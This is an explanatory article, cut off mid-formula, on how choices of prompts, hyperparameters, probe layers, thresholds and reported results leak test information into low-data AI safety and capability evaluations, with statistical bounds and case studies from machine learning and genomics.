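# Hidden information leakage in low-data safety and capability evaluations of AI models

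## What low-data and held-out evaluations promise, and how choices break the promise

An evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model, or a method built on it, gets questions or tasks right. Many evaluations also come with a claim about data. In a low-data evaluation, the claim is that the method learned from few or no labelled examples (items for which a person has already recorded the right answer). In a held-out evaluation, the claim is that nobody used the test items while building the model or method being tested. Safety researchers rely on both kinds because examples of the behaviour they want to catch are scarce, and because a detector has to work on cases nobody has collected yet.

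A low-data or held-out claim can fail even if nobody trains a model on forbidden data. This can happen when someone picks a prompt, a training setting or a part of the network to read because it scored well on data beyond the few examples they claim to have used, quite often on the test items themselves. This is leakage through choices, because the choice carries information from that data into the result.

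### A detector that "needs 16 examples"

A hypothetical team wants to catch harmful requests to a chatbot, so it builds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer). The team trains the probe on 16 labelled requests (the training data), eight harmful and eight harmless. It has to decide which of the chatbot's 32 layers the probe reads, how large a step each training update takes (the learning rate) and when to stop training. These settings, which people fix before or outside training, are called hyperparameters. The team also has to write the prompt, the text that goes around each request when the model reads it, such as "Is the following request dangerous?" If the detector were an agent that could search the web before giving its verdict, it would need a scaffold, the program that runs a model in a loop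 and gives it tools and memory.

The team happens to own 2,000 more labelled requests. It tries 200 combinations of layer, learning rate, stopping point and prompt, scores each one on the 2,000 and keeps the winner. Data with this job, choosing among finished candidates, are validation data. Then the team scores the winner once on 500 further requests, the test data, and announces a detector that needs only 16 labelled examples and reaches an AUROC of 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

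The 0.94 is a fair estimate of how this particular detector will do on similar requests, because no choice depended on the 500 requests, which makes them a sealed test set. But the claim that the detector needed only 16 examples is false. Its data budget, which counts every labelled example that went into the result, including those used to make choices, is 2,016. A second team that has only 16 labelled examples cannot repeat the search and will probably choose a worse layer and a worse prompt. The difference in performance between the two detectors is the tuning advantage. It is a real improvement, but it depends on labels the second team does not have.

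If the first team had not had a third file and had reported the winner's score on the 2,000 requests, its result would have contained a second error. The best of 200 scores is due partly to a good detector and partly to luck, and the part due to luck, called selection noise, disappears on fresh requests. Picking whatever scores best on the test data itself is called oracle selection, and it introduces both errors.

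Published work is usually more careful than the invented team, but counting the data behind a result can still be tricky. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to spot spam from one to ten positive examples and up to 1,750 negative ones, and ran a similar test on MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. For their main results they set aside no validation data, sensibly reasoning that someone with a handful of positives cannot spare any. But they took the layer for the main spam model from an earlier study, which had found it best for its own probes. And in an appendix, where they do tune one setting by cross-validation, the count of positive examples leaves out the tuning pool. The number of examples on the plot's axis is therefore smaller than the total amount of data used. They disclose these choices, and the effect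 may well be small, since they call spam a relatively simple concept for modern models.

### Three meanings of "few-shot"

A "shot" is one labelled example, and "few-shot learning" has meant at least three different things. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, separated them. They write $\mathcal{A}$ for the whole learning algorithm, prompt and hyperparameters included, and $R$ for random factors such as the order of the training examples. Everybody wants the $\mathcal{A}$ with the lowest expected loss on unseen data:

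$$\mathrm{EL}(\mathcal{A},R)=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}},D_{\text{val}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{\text{train}},R);\,D_{\text{val}}\big)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, so researchers estimate it, and the settings differ in the data they allow for the estimate.

In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the researcher tunes on many small datasets from other, related tasks. The detector team would tune on spam, insults and phishing, then move to harmful requests with its 16 examples. In tuned few-shot learning, the training set is small, but the researcher also has a large validation set from the same task. Perez and colleagues place the work on GPT-3 and on a method called ADAPET in this category. GPT-3's developers tried different prompt wordings and numbers of examples to raise validation accuracy, and ADAPET's developers also used validation accuracy to choose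 the prompt, the stopping point and other settings. In true few-shot learning, the few given examples are the only labelled data for both learning and tuning. The researcher can then estimate the loss only by reusing those examples, for instance by cross-validation, which here could mean training on 15 of the 16, scoring on the one left out, and repeating until each has been left out once.

Perez and colleagues argue that the tuned setting should not be called few-shot, since anyone with a large validation set could train on it. They therefore propose comparing a tuned few-shot method with ordinary supervised learning on the same total amount of data, $|D_{\text{train}}|+|D_{\text{val}}|$. Under this rule, the 16-example detector would be compared with a plain classifier trained on 2,016 requests, and it might well perform worse.

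They are also suspicious of papers that report setting hyperparameters by educated guess, because the algorithms in those papers are so elaborate that it is hard to see how anyone designed them without looking at validation scores. This is a plausible inference about how other people work, but a related practice is easier to document. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) describes how some image-classification work avoids a validation set by using default values that differ from one test dataset to the next, even though someone had to find out which default suits each dataset.

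Choosing a model using only the few examples allowed works poorly, which partly explains why people use extra data. In an experiment in *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), researchers adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a standard image dataset. With validation sets of 32 shots or fewer, the usual method of keeping the best-scoring candidate gave a worse classifier than the unadapted CLIP. Perez and colleagues likewise found that choosing with the few examples alone barely beat choosing at random.

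Tuning a few-shot method on extra labelled data does no harm if the paper discloses it. *LE-GDA* (2026), another method for adapting CLIP, calls its protocol "validation-assisted". ImageNet results usually come from testing on the official validation images, but the paper reports reserving ten of those images per class for choosing settings and testing on the other 40. With one training image per class, the method therefore uses ten times as many labelled images for choosing settings as for training.

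### The channels

The detector team made four choices using its 2,000 requests. A real evaluation involves more choices, and different people make them at different times, so often nobody knows all of them.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The researcher who runs the test | Scores of earlier wordings, on validation or test items |
| Which examples the prompt shows, and in what order | The same researcher, or a search program | A labelled pool larger than the examples on show |
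| Learning rate and similar settings | The engineer who trains the method | A validation set, or defaults from papers that tuned on the same dataset |
| Stopping point | The training code | Validation loss after each pass through the training data |
| Probe layer | The interpretability researcher | A sweep over layers, sometimes someone else's |
| Probe sign | The same researcher | A few labels, or the test labels |
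| Decision threshold | Whoever reports or deploys the detector | Ordinary harmless traffic, a validation set or the test scores |
| Random seed | Whoever reruns the experiment | The scores of the finished runs |
| Scaffold | The evaluating organisation or the model's developer | A development set (tasks open to free inspection and tuning), often from the same benchmark |
| Grading rules | The benchmark's authors, then each evaluator who adapts them | A sample of model answers to the test items |
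| Which results to report | The authors of the paper or product launch | All the final scores |

Even a choice as small as the sign of a probe, which is a single bit, can change the result. A method that finds a direction in the activations without labels does not determine which end means "harmful", so someone has to choose. If they choose wrong, an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Using the test labels to choose the sign prevents this, but it also raises the score of any useless direction to at least 0.5.

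The choice of layer often depends on noise. In a demonstration in *Undercurrent* (2026), a software package for running probes inside live systems, the developers trained toxicity probes on five layers of the small model GPT-2, using 2,000 labelled comments in all. Every layer but the first scored within about 0.015 AUROC of the others, while the sampling error of the 300-comment test set was roughly 0.02, so the developers concluded that they could not name a best layer. If they had picked the top-scoring layer and reported its score, that score would have partly reflected noise. Picking the best-scoring random seed creates the same problem, except that no seed is truly better than another. Averaging over several seeds, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with ten, removes this source of leakage.

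Thresholds deserve more suspicion than they get, partly because AUROC does not depend on them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) set a threshold for detecting harmful requests on one collection and kept it for a new test of 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones on the same topics. With Llama as the underlying model, the detector blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Moving the threshold after seeing the new scores would have given a better result but a worse forecast of performance on the next new collection. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) followed the cleaner order. It fixed the threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, and only then measured that the detector caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in held-out traces. Training used up to a million labelled chunks, however, and the paper made no low-data claim.

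An agent's score partly measures its scaffold. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models write fixes for real reported problems in open-source software, evaluators use their own scaffolds. The research group Epoch AI "significantly upgraded" its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so scores from before and after the change do not measure quite the same thing. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported that the benchmark's maintainers ran current models through one small common agent with public prompts, which at least rules out a separate tuned scaffold for each model. Developers' announcements tend to be vaguer, and Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that they give very little information about tools, prompts or sampling.

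The wording of a grader's instructions can change a safety score even when the responses being graded stay the same. Zhang (2026) tested this in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* using HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours for which a second model, the judge, decides whether each response is harmful. Zhang wrote 12 instructions for the judge, all with the same definition of harm, and kept the judge model and the responses fixed. The measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. Zhang was not trying to flatter any model and cannot say which instruction is the most accurate. The 24-point range therefore shows how much someone could change DeepSeek V3's score by picking an instruction after seeing the results, not how much anyone has done so.

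The last row of the table includes all the others. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports a simulation that tested whether language models "anchor" on an irrelevant number, using 2,430 variants of model, prompt, question and analysis. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. An author could publish any one of them, and readers would not see the abandoned variants. Each variant takes seconds to run and costs cents, so there is also little to stop an author from searching through many of them.

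### Contamination is a different fault

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Many writers call this "data leakage", which can cause confusion. In *Chasing Shadows*, a review of 72 papers on language models and security, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) use that term and list sensitivity to prompt wording as a separate pitfall. Each pitfall appeared in more than a fifth of the papers. When they deliberately included 20% of the test data in fine-tuning, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

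*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models fresh from pre-training) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them continue writing past the answer. Some wrote out other test questions with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, counting only complete matches; DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0%. Marking every recited item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This penalty is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those items without relying on memory, but strict matching also misses items the model memorized only loosely.

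Contamination was also one of two reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had published this set of 500 human-vetted SWE-bench tasks in August 2024 and used such scores for safety planning as well as product launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the reference fix or the exact task wording for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from a task's ID number. The other reason was faulty tests or descriptions, which OpenAI found in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It retracted the recommendation, as Ganhotra recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting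 AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

Deleting every contaminated item, or writing a new test that no model has ever seen, stops recall from helping. But if a developer then runs 50 scaffolds on the clean items and publishes the best score, that score still contains a tuning advantage and selection noise, because information about the items can enter through the choice of scaffold without passing through the model's weights. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to carry an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements of the tests, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. That would expose a good deal of contamination, but it would not include the number of scaffolds the developer tried and rejected.

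*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) documents a leak caused by feature selection. Two programs, ModelGPT and SWAB, predict which vision-language model will do best on a new task. The standard protocol held the new task out when fitting the predictor, but the predictor's input features had been chosen based on average performance over all tasks, including the held-out one. Cleaning the predictor's training data would not have removed the leak, because the held-out task was never in it. The fix was to choose the features again for each new task without using that task's results.

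### Why low-data safety evaluations are exposed

Safety test sets are small. Two of HarmBench's seven categories have 22 and 25 items, so one changed verdict moves the rate for either category by at least four percentage points. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is 10%, an estimate from 70 harmless requests has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of similar detectors.

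It is hard to get more labels, and for some behaviours it is unclear what the correct label would be. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. One of their cases comes from MASK, the benchmark in Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty test. A model playing a secret agent assures the President that all documents are secure, in a reply that includes stage directions. Under MASK's rules this is a lie, but Smith and colleagues think it may be fiction writing. A team with 40 examples it trusts will hesitate to set half of them aside for validation, and the easy alternative is to tune and report results on the same 40.

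Evaluators have many settings to choose, and when they test for dangerous capabilities, searching over those settings is part of the job. They owe the public an estimate of the most a model can do, so they use elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning until the model performs at its best. Even for a simple detector, 32 layers, ten prompts, five learning rates and four stopping points make 6,400 candidates, and a test like the one with 70 requests per class has 140 items for distinguishing them.

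## How choosing the best option raises a score

The best of several scores usually overstates what a team working within the claimed data budget could reach, and the excess is the sum of selection noise and the tuning advantage. Write $f(a)$ for the true accuracy of an option $a$, such as a prompt, meaning the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar items, and $\hat f(a)$ for its score on the items at hand. Let $\hat a$ be the winner and $a_0$ the option that a team without the extra labels would have used. Then

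$$\hat f(\hat a)-f(a_0)=\underbrace{\hat f(\hat a)-f(\hat a)}_{\text{selection noise}}+\underbrace{f(\hat a)-f(a_0)}_{\text{tuning advantage}}$$

Suppose the winning prompt scores 72% on the items used to choose it and 66% on several thousand fresh ones, while the default prompt, which anyone can use without labels, scores 60%. For a team with no labels, the reported 72% is 12 points too high, with six points from selection noise and six from tuning advantage. Testing on fresh data would remove only the selection noise, lowering the score to 66%. Removing the tuning advantage as well requires a second experiment that repeats the choice using only the labels the claim allows and then tests the chosen prompt. This experiment is necessary only for claims about performance with few or no labels.

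Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two automatic search methods to produce candidate prompts for 11 open-weight language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. They then scored each shortlist of prompts on a separate pool of questions and reported the top score from that pool. On average, this score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. The reference is a weighted average over the shortlist with nearly equal weights, so the gap reflects both luck and real differences between prompts. Another of their comparisons helps separate the two. They chose the winner on half of the pool, scored it on the other half and averaged the results over ten such splits. For mathematics prompts from random search, the gap fell only from 3.1 to 2.3 points, which suggests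 that most of it came from real differences between prompts. For law prompts from the other method, DSPy, it fell from 1.0 to 0.1, so nearly all of it was luck.

### The size of the luck

If a prompt gets each item right with probability $p$, its score over $n$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is roughly how far the score typically falls from the true accuracy $p$. At 60% accuracy and 100 items, that is 4.9 percentage points.

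Now give 20 prompts the same 100-item test. All 20 have a true accuracy of exactly 60%, so nobody can gain anything by choosing, but the scores scatter around 60% and somebody reports the top one. If the errors are independent, the scores behave much like 20 draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Write $\kappa_k$ for the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Then

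$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\hat f(a_i)\Big]-p\;\approx\;\kappa_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 20 draws, $\kappa$ is about 1.87, so the best score is about 9 points too high on average, or 69% for a prompt whose true score is 60%. With 1,000 items, the standard error drops to 1.5 points and the average excess to about 3. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) recounts that researchers knew it from auctions, genetics and clinical trials well before many people looked for it in language models.

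The table gives the average excess in percentage points for equally good options with a true accuracy of 60%.

| Options tried | $\kappa_k$ | 100 items, independent errors | 1,000 items, independent errors | 100 items, error correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

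Trying 1,000 options instead of 20 less than doubles the excess, whereas making the test set ten times as large cuts it by about two thirds. Much of the excess comes from the first few options. Comparing only five prompts on 100 items, which few people would consider a search, already inflates the best score by almost 6 points if the errors are independent.

The prompts' errors are rarely independent. All 20 prompts face the same 100 items, so if the sample contains many hard ones, all 20 scores fall together. This shared error makes every score less certain but doesn't affect which prompt wins. Only the error specific to each prompt raises the winner's score through selection. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation $\rho$, the prompt-specific part has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the full standard error. At $\rho=0.8$ the factor is 0.45, which reduces the 9-point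 increase calculated for independent errors to about 4 points.

Anyone with item-by-item results can roughly estimate $\rho$ by counting disagreements. Two prompts that are each 60% accurate disagree on about 48 of 100 items if their errors are independent, and on about 10 if the correlation is 0.8. Prompts that differ by a few words will probably disagree on closer to 10. Probes on distant layers may disagree more often.

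The same arithmetic applies to the simple detector, which has 6,400 possible combinations of settings and was tested on 140 items. If every combination had a true accuracy of 80%, the best one would score about 93% on average if the combinations' errors were independent, and about 86% if those errors had a correlation of 0.8.

Random seeds are a convenient check on the formula because no seed is truly better than another. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect of picking the best seed on nearly 2,000 tabular datasets with yes-or-no labels. For random forests, which vote over many randomized decision trees, the best of five seeds raised AUROC by 0.012, the best of ten by 0.016 and the best of 100 by 0.026. Roth fits a logarithmic curve to these figures, but the expected maximum also fits them. It grows by a factor of 2.16 between five draws and 100, and the measured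 inflation grew by a factor of 2.17. For logistic regression, the inflation was zero however many seeds Roth tried, because training produces the same model every time and the errors are therefore perfectly correlated.

### When some options really are better

So far all the options have been equally good, which makes the tuning advantage zero. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the more realistic case, in which the options' true accuracies also vary. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true accuracies and $e$ the standard deviation of the error peculiar to each option. If both follow bell curves, the winner's lead over the average option, and the share of that lead which is real, are on average

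$$\text{measured lead}=\kappa_k\sqrt{s^2+e^2},\qquad \text{real share}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Suppose the true accuracies of 20 prompts spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement errors are independent. On 100 items, the highest-scoring prompt leads the average prompt by 10.7 points, of which 2.9 are real and 7.8 are luck. On 1,000 items, it leads by 6.3 points, of which 5.0 are real. The larger test set selects a better prompt but gives it a lower score, so a team that tuned on less data may well publish a higher score than a team that tuned on more.

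Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote several new versions, usually four, and the researchers scored each one on a small selection set and on hundreds of held-out items. Across nine setups and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted the share of the lead that was real with an average error of 6 percentage points. With 16 items, that share ranged from 1% to 51%. Runs that reused the same selection items every round ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

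Roth tried a similar split on the tabular data. Oracle selection, or picking the best of ten model configurations by test score, raised AUROC by 0.040 on average compared with picking one at random. Roth used the gain from picking the best of ten seeds to measure luck. By this measure, luck made up about 95% of the gain on datasets cut down to 50 rows and 88% at 2,000 rows. At 100,000 rows it made up only 8%, and nearly all of the 0.035 gain that remained came from real differences between the models. Roth does not count the real part as leakage, since the purpose of model selection is to find better models. That is fair for someone who has the labels. But when the claim is about performance with few labels, the real part is the tuning advantage, and a very large test set does not shrink it.

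The general trend is believable, but the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The gain from seed-picking fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, while under the usual square-root law it would have fallen only to about 0.037. The collection of datasets also changed between those two sizes. In addition, the baseline comparison should give roughly zero, because with a single configuration there is nothing to choose, but it gave −0.021.

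### A limit on the bias

The expected-maximum formula needs a known number of options and a simple rule for choosing. People who build evaluations work less tidily. They look at some scores, drop a layer, rewrite a prompt, look again, and stop when the result seems good. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that covers this kind of behaviour too. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ be all the results someone could end up reporting, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ their true values, and $T$ the one they do report. If the error of each result has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

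$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

Here $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. It measures how much the scores on this sample determine which result gets reported. If the choice would be the same whatever the scores, $I$ is zero and so is the bias. If the scores alone determine the choice and every option is equally likely to win, $I$ reaches its maximum, $\log m$ (the natural logarithm).

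For items marked right or wrong, $\sigma$ is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$, or 5 points with 100 items. Choosing one of 20 prompts conveys at most $\log 20\approx 3.0$ units of information, so the bias is at most $5\times\sqrt{6.0}$, or about 12 points. This bound is looser than the 9 points calculated earlier for equally good prompts with independent errors, but it holds for any pattern of correlation and any mixture of good and bad prompts.

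The limit on the bias grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so adding options raises it slowly. With 1,000 options instead of 20, the limit rises from 12 points to about 19. The size of the test set has a stronger effect, but halving the limit still takes four times as many items. To guarantee a bias of at most 2 points, an evaluator needs about 3,700 items when choosing among 20 options and about 8,600 when choosing among 1,000. Few safety benchmarks have that many. However, heavy reuse of some very large image test sets did less harm than one might expect.

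The options are hard to count because $m$ includes results that nobody computed but that somebody would have computed if the data had looked different. Russo and Zou give the example of an invented analyst, Bob, who wants to know which of 2,000 genes best tracks weight loss. Bob has weights from three points in time. He looks at the averages, chooses the change between the second and third measurements, drops the less active half of the genes and reports the strongest correlation among the remaining 1,000. He computed 1,000 correlations, but different data could have led him to any of 6,000. Similarly, ten successive yes-or-no decisions about a prompt, each guided by the score so far, can lead to any of 1,024 prompts. The researcher may remember trying only about ten, but the limit on the bias is that for a choice among 1,024.

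Counting the options gives only the worst case, and some choices carry far less information than the count suggests. If one option is clearly the best, it will win on almost any sample, so chance has little effect on the choice. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 options, only one of which was truly better than the rest, and found that the bias shrank as that option's advantage grew. A choice can also depend heavily on the data without introducing bias. For example, if measurements of gene activity follow a bell curve, an analyst can select the gene whose activity varies most and report its average activity without bias, because the sample variance is independent of the sample average in such data.

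Even choosing just a probe's sign by its test score measurably inflates that score. On 100 balanced items, this choice raises a useless probe's average accuracy from 50% to 54%. The choice carries at most $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats of information, so the bound allows a bias of up to 5.9 percentage points.

In practice, nobody can measure the mutual information between a researcher's decisions and a set of scores, so the bound is more useful for planning than for correcting a published number. The bound also does not apply to the tuning advantage, because $\mu_T$ is the true accuracy of the chosen option. A sealed test set makes the mutual information zero without reducing the tuning advantage.

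### Gene selection and the colon data

Biologists ran into this problem early because their datasets have few samples but thousands of measurements per sample. Around 2000, several teams reported that they could recognize cancers with hardly any errors from the activity of two or three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets behind such claims. One had 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours, with measurements of 2,000 genes. The other had 72 leukaemia samples, with measurements of 7,129 genes.

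The earlier teams had started cross-validation too late. They first used all the samples to find the genes that best separated the classes, then cross-validated a classifier on those genes, leaving out one sample at a time. The classifier never trained on the sample it was tested on, but the teams had already used that sample's label to choose the genes. Ambroise and McLachlan instead chose the genes again in each round, without using the samples held out for that round. With one standard classifier, the error rose from 6.5% to about 15% on the colon data, and from zero to about 5% on the leukaemia data. They also split the colon samples in half 50 times, chose genes and trained a second type of classifier on one half, and tested it on the other. The lowest average error they found for any number of genes was 17.5%.

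Then they shuffled the colon labels, so that no gene could predict them except by chance, and repeated the analysis 20 times. The faulty procedure gave an error of around 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128. The corrected procedure gave 40 to 45%, about what guessing should give with these class sizes.

The information bound helps explain how the error could fall so far. There are about $6\times10^{21}$ ways to pick eight genes out of 2,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 50. If each of the 62 samples counts as one test item, which is only roughly right for cross-validation, the bound allows a bias of 64 percentage points, more than the 50 points between chance and a perfect score. A researcher runs the same risk by using every labelled prompt to pick eight neurons out of several thousand and only then cross-validating a probe on them.

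Choosing among finished classifiers biases the error estimate less than choosing genes does, but still substantially. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, shuffled the labels of the same colon data and of a prostate cancer dataset with 102 samples. They ran 124 variants of ordinary classifiers, all with gene selection correctly inside the cross-validation, and recorded the best result. The typical variant had an error of 43% on the colon data and 52% on the prostate data, while the best of the 124 typically had 31% and 41%. Picking the best variant therefore lowered the estimated error by 12 and 11 points, even though the shuffled labels left nothing to learn. The expected-maximum formula gives about 16 and 13 points for independent errors, but many of the variants were closely related, so somewhat smaller gains are expected.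 Much of the gain came from choosing among ten basic methods, and adding all the finer settings increased it only moderately.

In another experiment, Boulesteix and Strobl restored the true labels and repeated the search on random subsets containing 60 to 95% of the samples. The best error stayed at 12 to 13% on the colon data and 5 to 6% on the prostate data, whatever the subset size. The classifiers did get worse with fewer samples, but their scores also became noisier, so the best of the 124 scores benefited more from luck, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Anyone who plotted only the best score against the amount of data would have concluded that the method works just as well with 40% less data.

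### Weak signals inflate most

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of leakage on the same brain scans. The study used four datasets of young people's scans, ranging from about 400 to almost 8,000 participants, to predict age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test. The inputs were the strengths of about 36,000 connections between brain regions, and the performance measure was the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual values. The correct procedure used only the training participants to pick the 5% of connections most related to the outcome, while the leaky version used all participants.

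In one collection, the scans had almost no predictive value for attention problems, with a correlation of 0.01 without leakage. Leaky selection raised it to 0.48, which many readers would consider a respectable result. It added 0.17 to a correlation of 0.30 for the reasoning score, but only 0.03 to a correlation of 0.80 for age. When the real signal is strong, selection with or without leakage finds much the same pattern, but when the signal is weak, leaky selection picks up many coincidences. This should concern safety researchers, because the signal for a subtle behaviour is likely to be weak, more like the one for attention problems than the one for age.

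Adding duplicate scans of some participants, so that the same person could appear in both training and test data, also raised the scores. When 20% of participants had duplicates, the score for predicting attention problems rose by 0.28, compared with 0.14 for predicting the reasoning score and 0.04 for age. This is contamination rather than leakage through choices, but it also inflates scores most where the signal is weakest.

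Leaky feature selection did the least harm in the largest collection, which has thousands of participants, so selection picks much the same connections whichever of them are left out. The effect of a leak was also harder to predict in small samples. Rosenblatt and colleagues drew subsets of 100 to 400 participants and let members of the same family appear in both the training and test data, a leak that barely matters in the full data. With 100 participants, the change in $r$ for the reasoning score ranged from −0.34 to +0.25 in one collection. With 400, it ranged from −0.12 to +0.13. Taking the median over repeated splits narrowed the range but did not correct for leaky feature selection. They did not test choosing hyperparameters on test data, so their feature selection results are their most relevant evidence about the choices an AI evaluator makes.

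### Leaks that do almost nothing

Computing even an average over training and test data together is wrong in principle, as textbooks warn, but in experiments such leaks barely raised scores. Roth included the test rows when rescaling the inputs, compressing them, removing outliers, sorting values into bins and applying several similar steps. No version raised AUROC by more than 0.005 on average, and a chain of three such steps lowered it slightly. Rosenblatt and colleagues corrected for differences between scanning sites across all participants at once, which changed $r$ by at most 0.01. Removing the influence of age, sex and head motion in the same leaky way lowered $r$ by up to 0.09.

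None of these steps uses the labels. They set a few numbers by averaging over many rows, and those numbers carry almost no information about which test items the model will get right. The effect of using labels is clearest when a category, such as a city, is turned into a number. AUROC rose by 0.0006 when Roth gave the categories arbitrary codes using all the rows, but by 0.021 when Roth replaced each category with the average label of its rows, including test rows. If a city appears in only one row, that average is the row's label. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, got a similar rise of 0.024 for average labels in a smaller benchmark, and found that the inflation became much worse as categories became sparser.

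Even choosing features with the test labels can be harmless if there are few features and many rows. Roth measured an inflation of 0.001 on typical datasets, 0.018 on those with more than one feature for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 on some with about as many features as rows. The ratio of features to rows is far higher for brain scans with 36,000 connections and a few hundred participants, and for most probes trained on a handful of examples. For an evaluator with limited time, rescaling activations on the full dataset is therefore a minor concern compared with using that dataset to choose the layer.

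### How often it happens

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in published research, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. The total depends on which fields people have checked, so it is not a rate. Individual reviews give a better idea of how common the problem can be. One found faults in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, and another in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions.

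The list also covers much more than leakage through choices, including duplicated records, papers with no test set and inputs that give away the answer. Nine of its 41 reviews mention feature selection on training and test data together. Those nine account for 159 of the 648 papers, but many of the 159 may have had some other fault instead. The list has no category for hyperparameters or prompts picked by test score. This is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because readers of a finished paper can seldom detect it.

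Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four studies in which complex models had seemed to predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in all four. One study had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. The errors in the other three came from how they filled in missing values, a routine step that seems harmless on average.

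## Prompts and hyperparameters in few-shot tests of language and image models

In 2021, Perez and colleagues made the clearest measurement of a tuning advantage in language models. At the time, a good prompt seemed to be worth many labelled examples. They suspected this was partly because researchers had used many labelled examples to choose the prompts, so they compared prompts chosen using only a handful of examples with prompts chosen on held-out data.

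### Choosing a prompt from five examples

The main test used LAMA, a collection of simple facts with the last word missing, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covered 41 relations, including place of birth, and left out facts that the subject's name gives away, such as which company made the Apple Watch. An answer counted as right only if the model's most likely next word, out of about 20,000 candidates, was correct. The nine models ranged from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. Each relation had about 12 candidate prompts, including one written by a person, machine paraphrases and phrases mined from Wikipedia.

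They tried two ways to choose among the prompts with five solved examples. Cross-validation leaves out one example at a time and checks how well the model predicts it from the candidate prompt and the other four. Minimum description length (MDL) goes through the examples in order and checks how well the model predicts each one from those before it. Write $\mathcal{L}_i(S)$ for the loss on example $i$ after the model has seen the examples in $S$, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With $N$ examples, a prompt's two scores are

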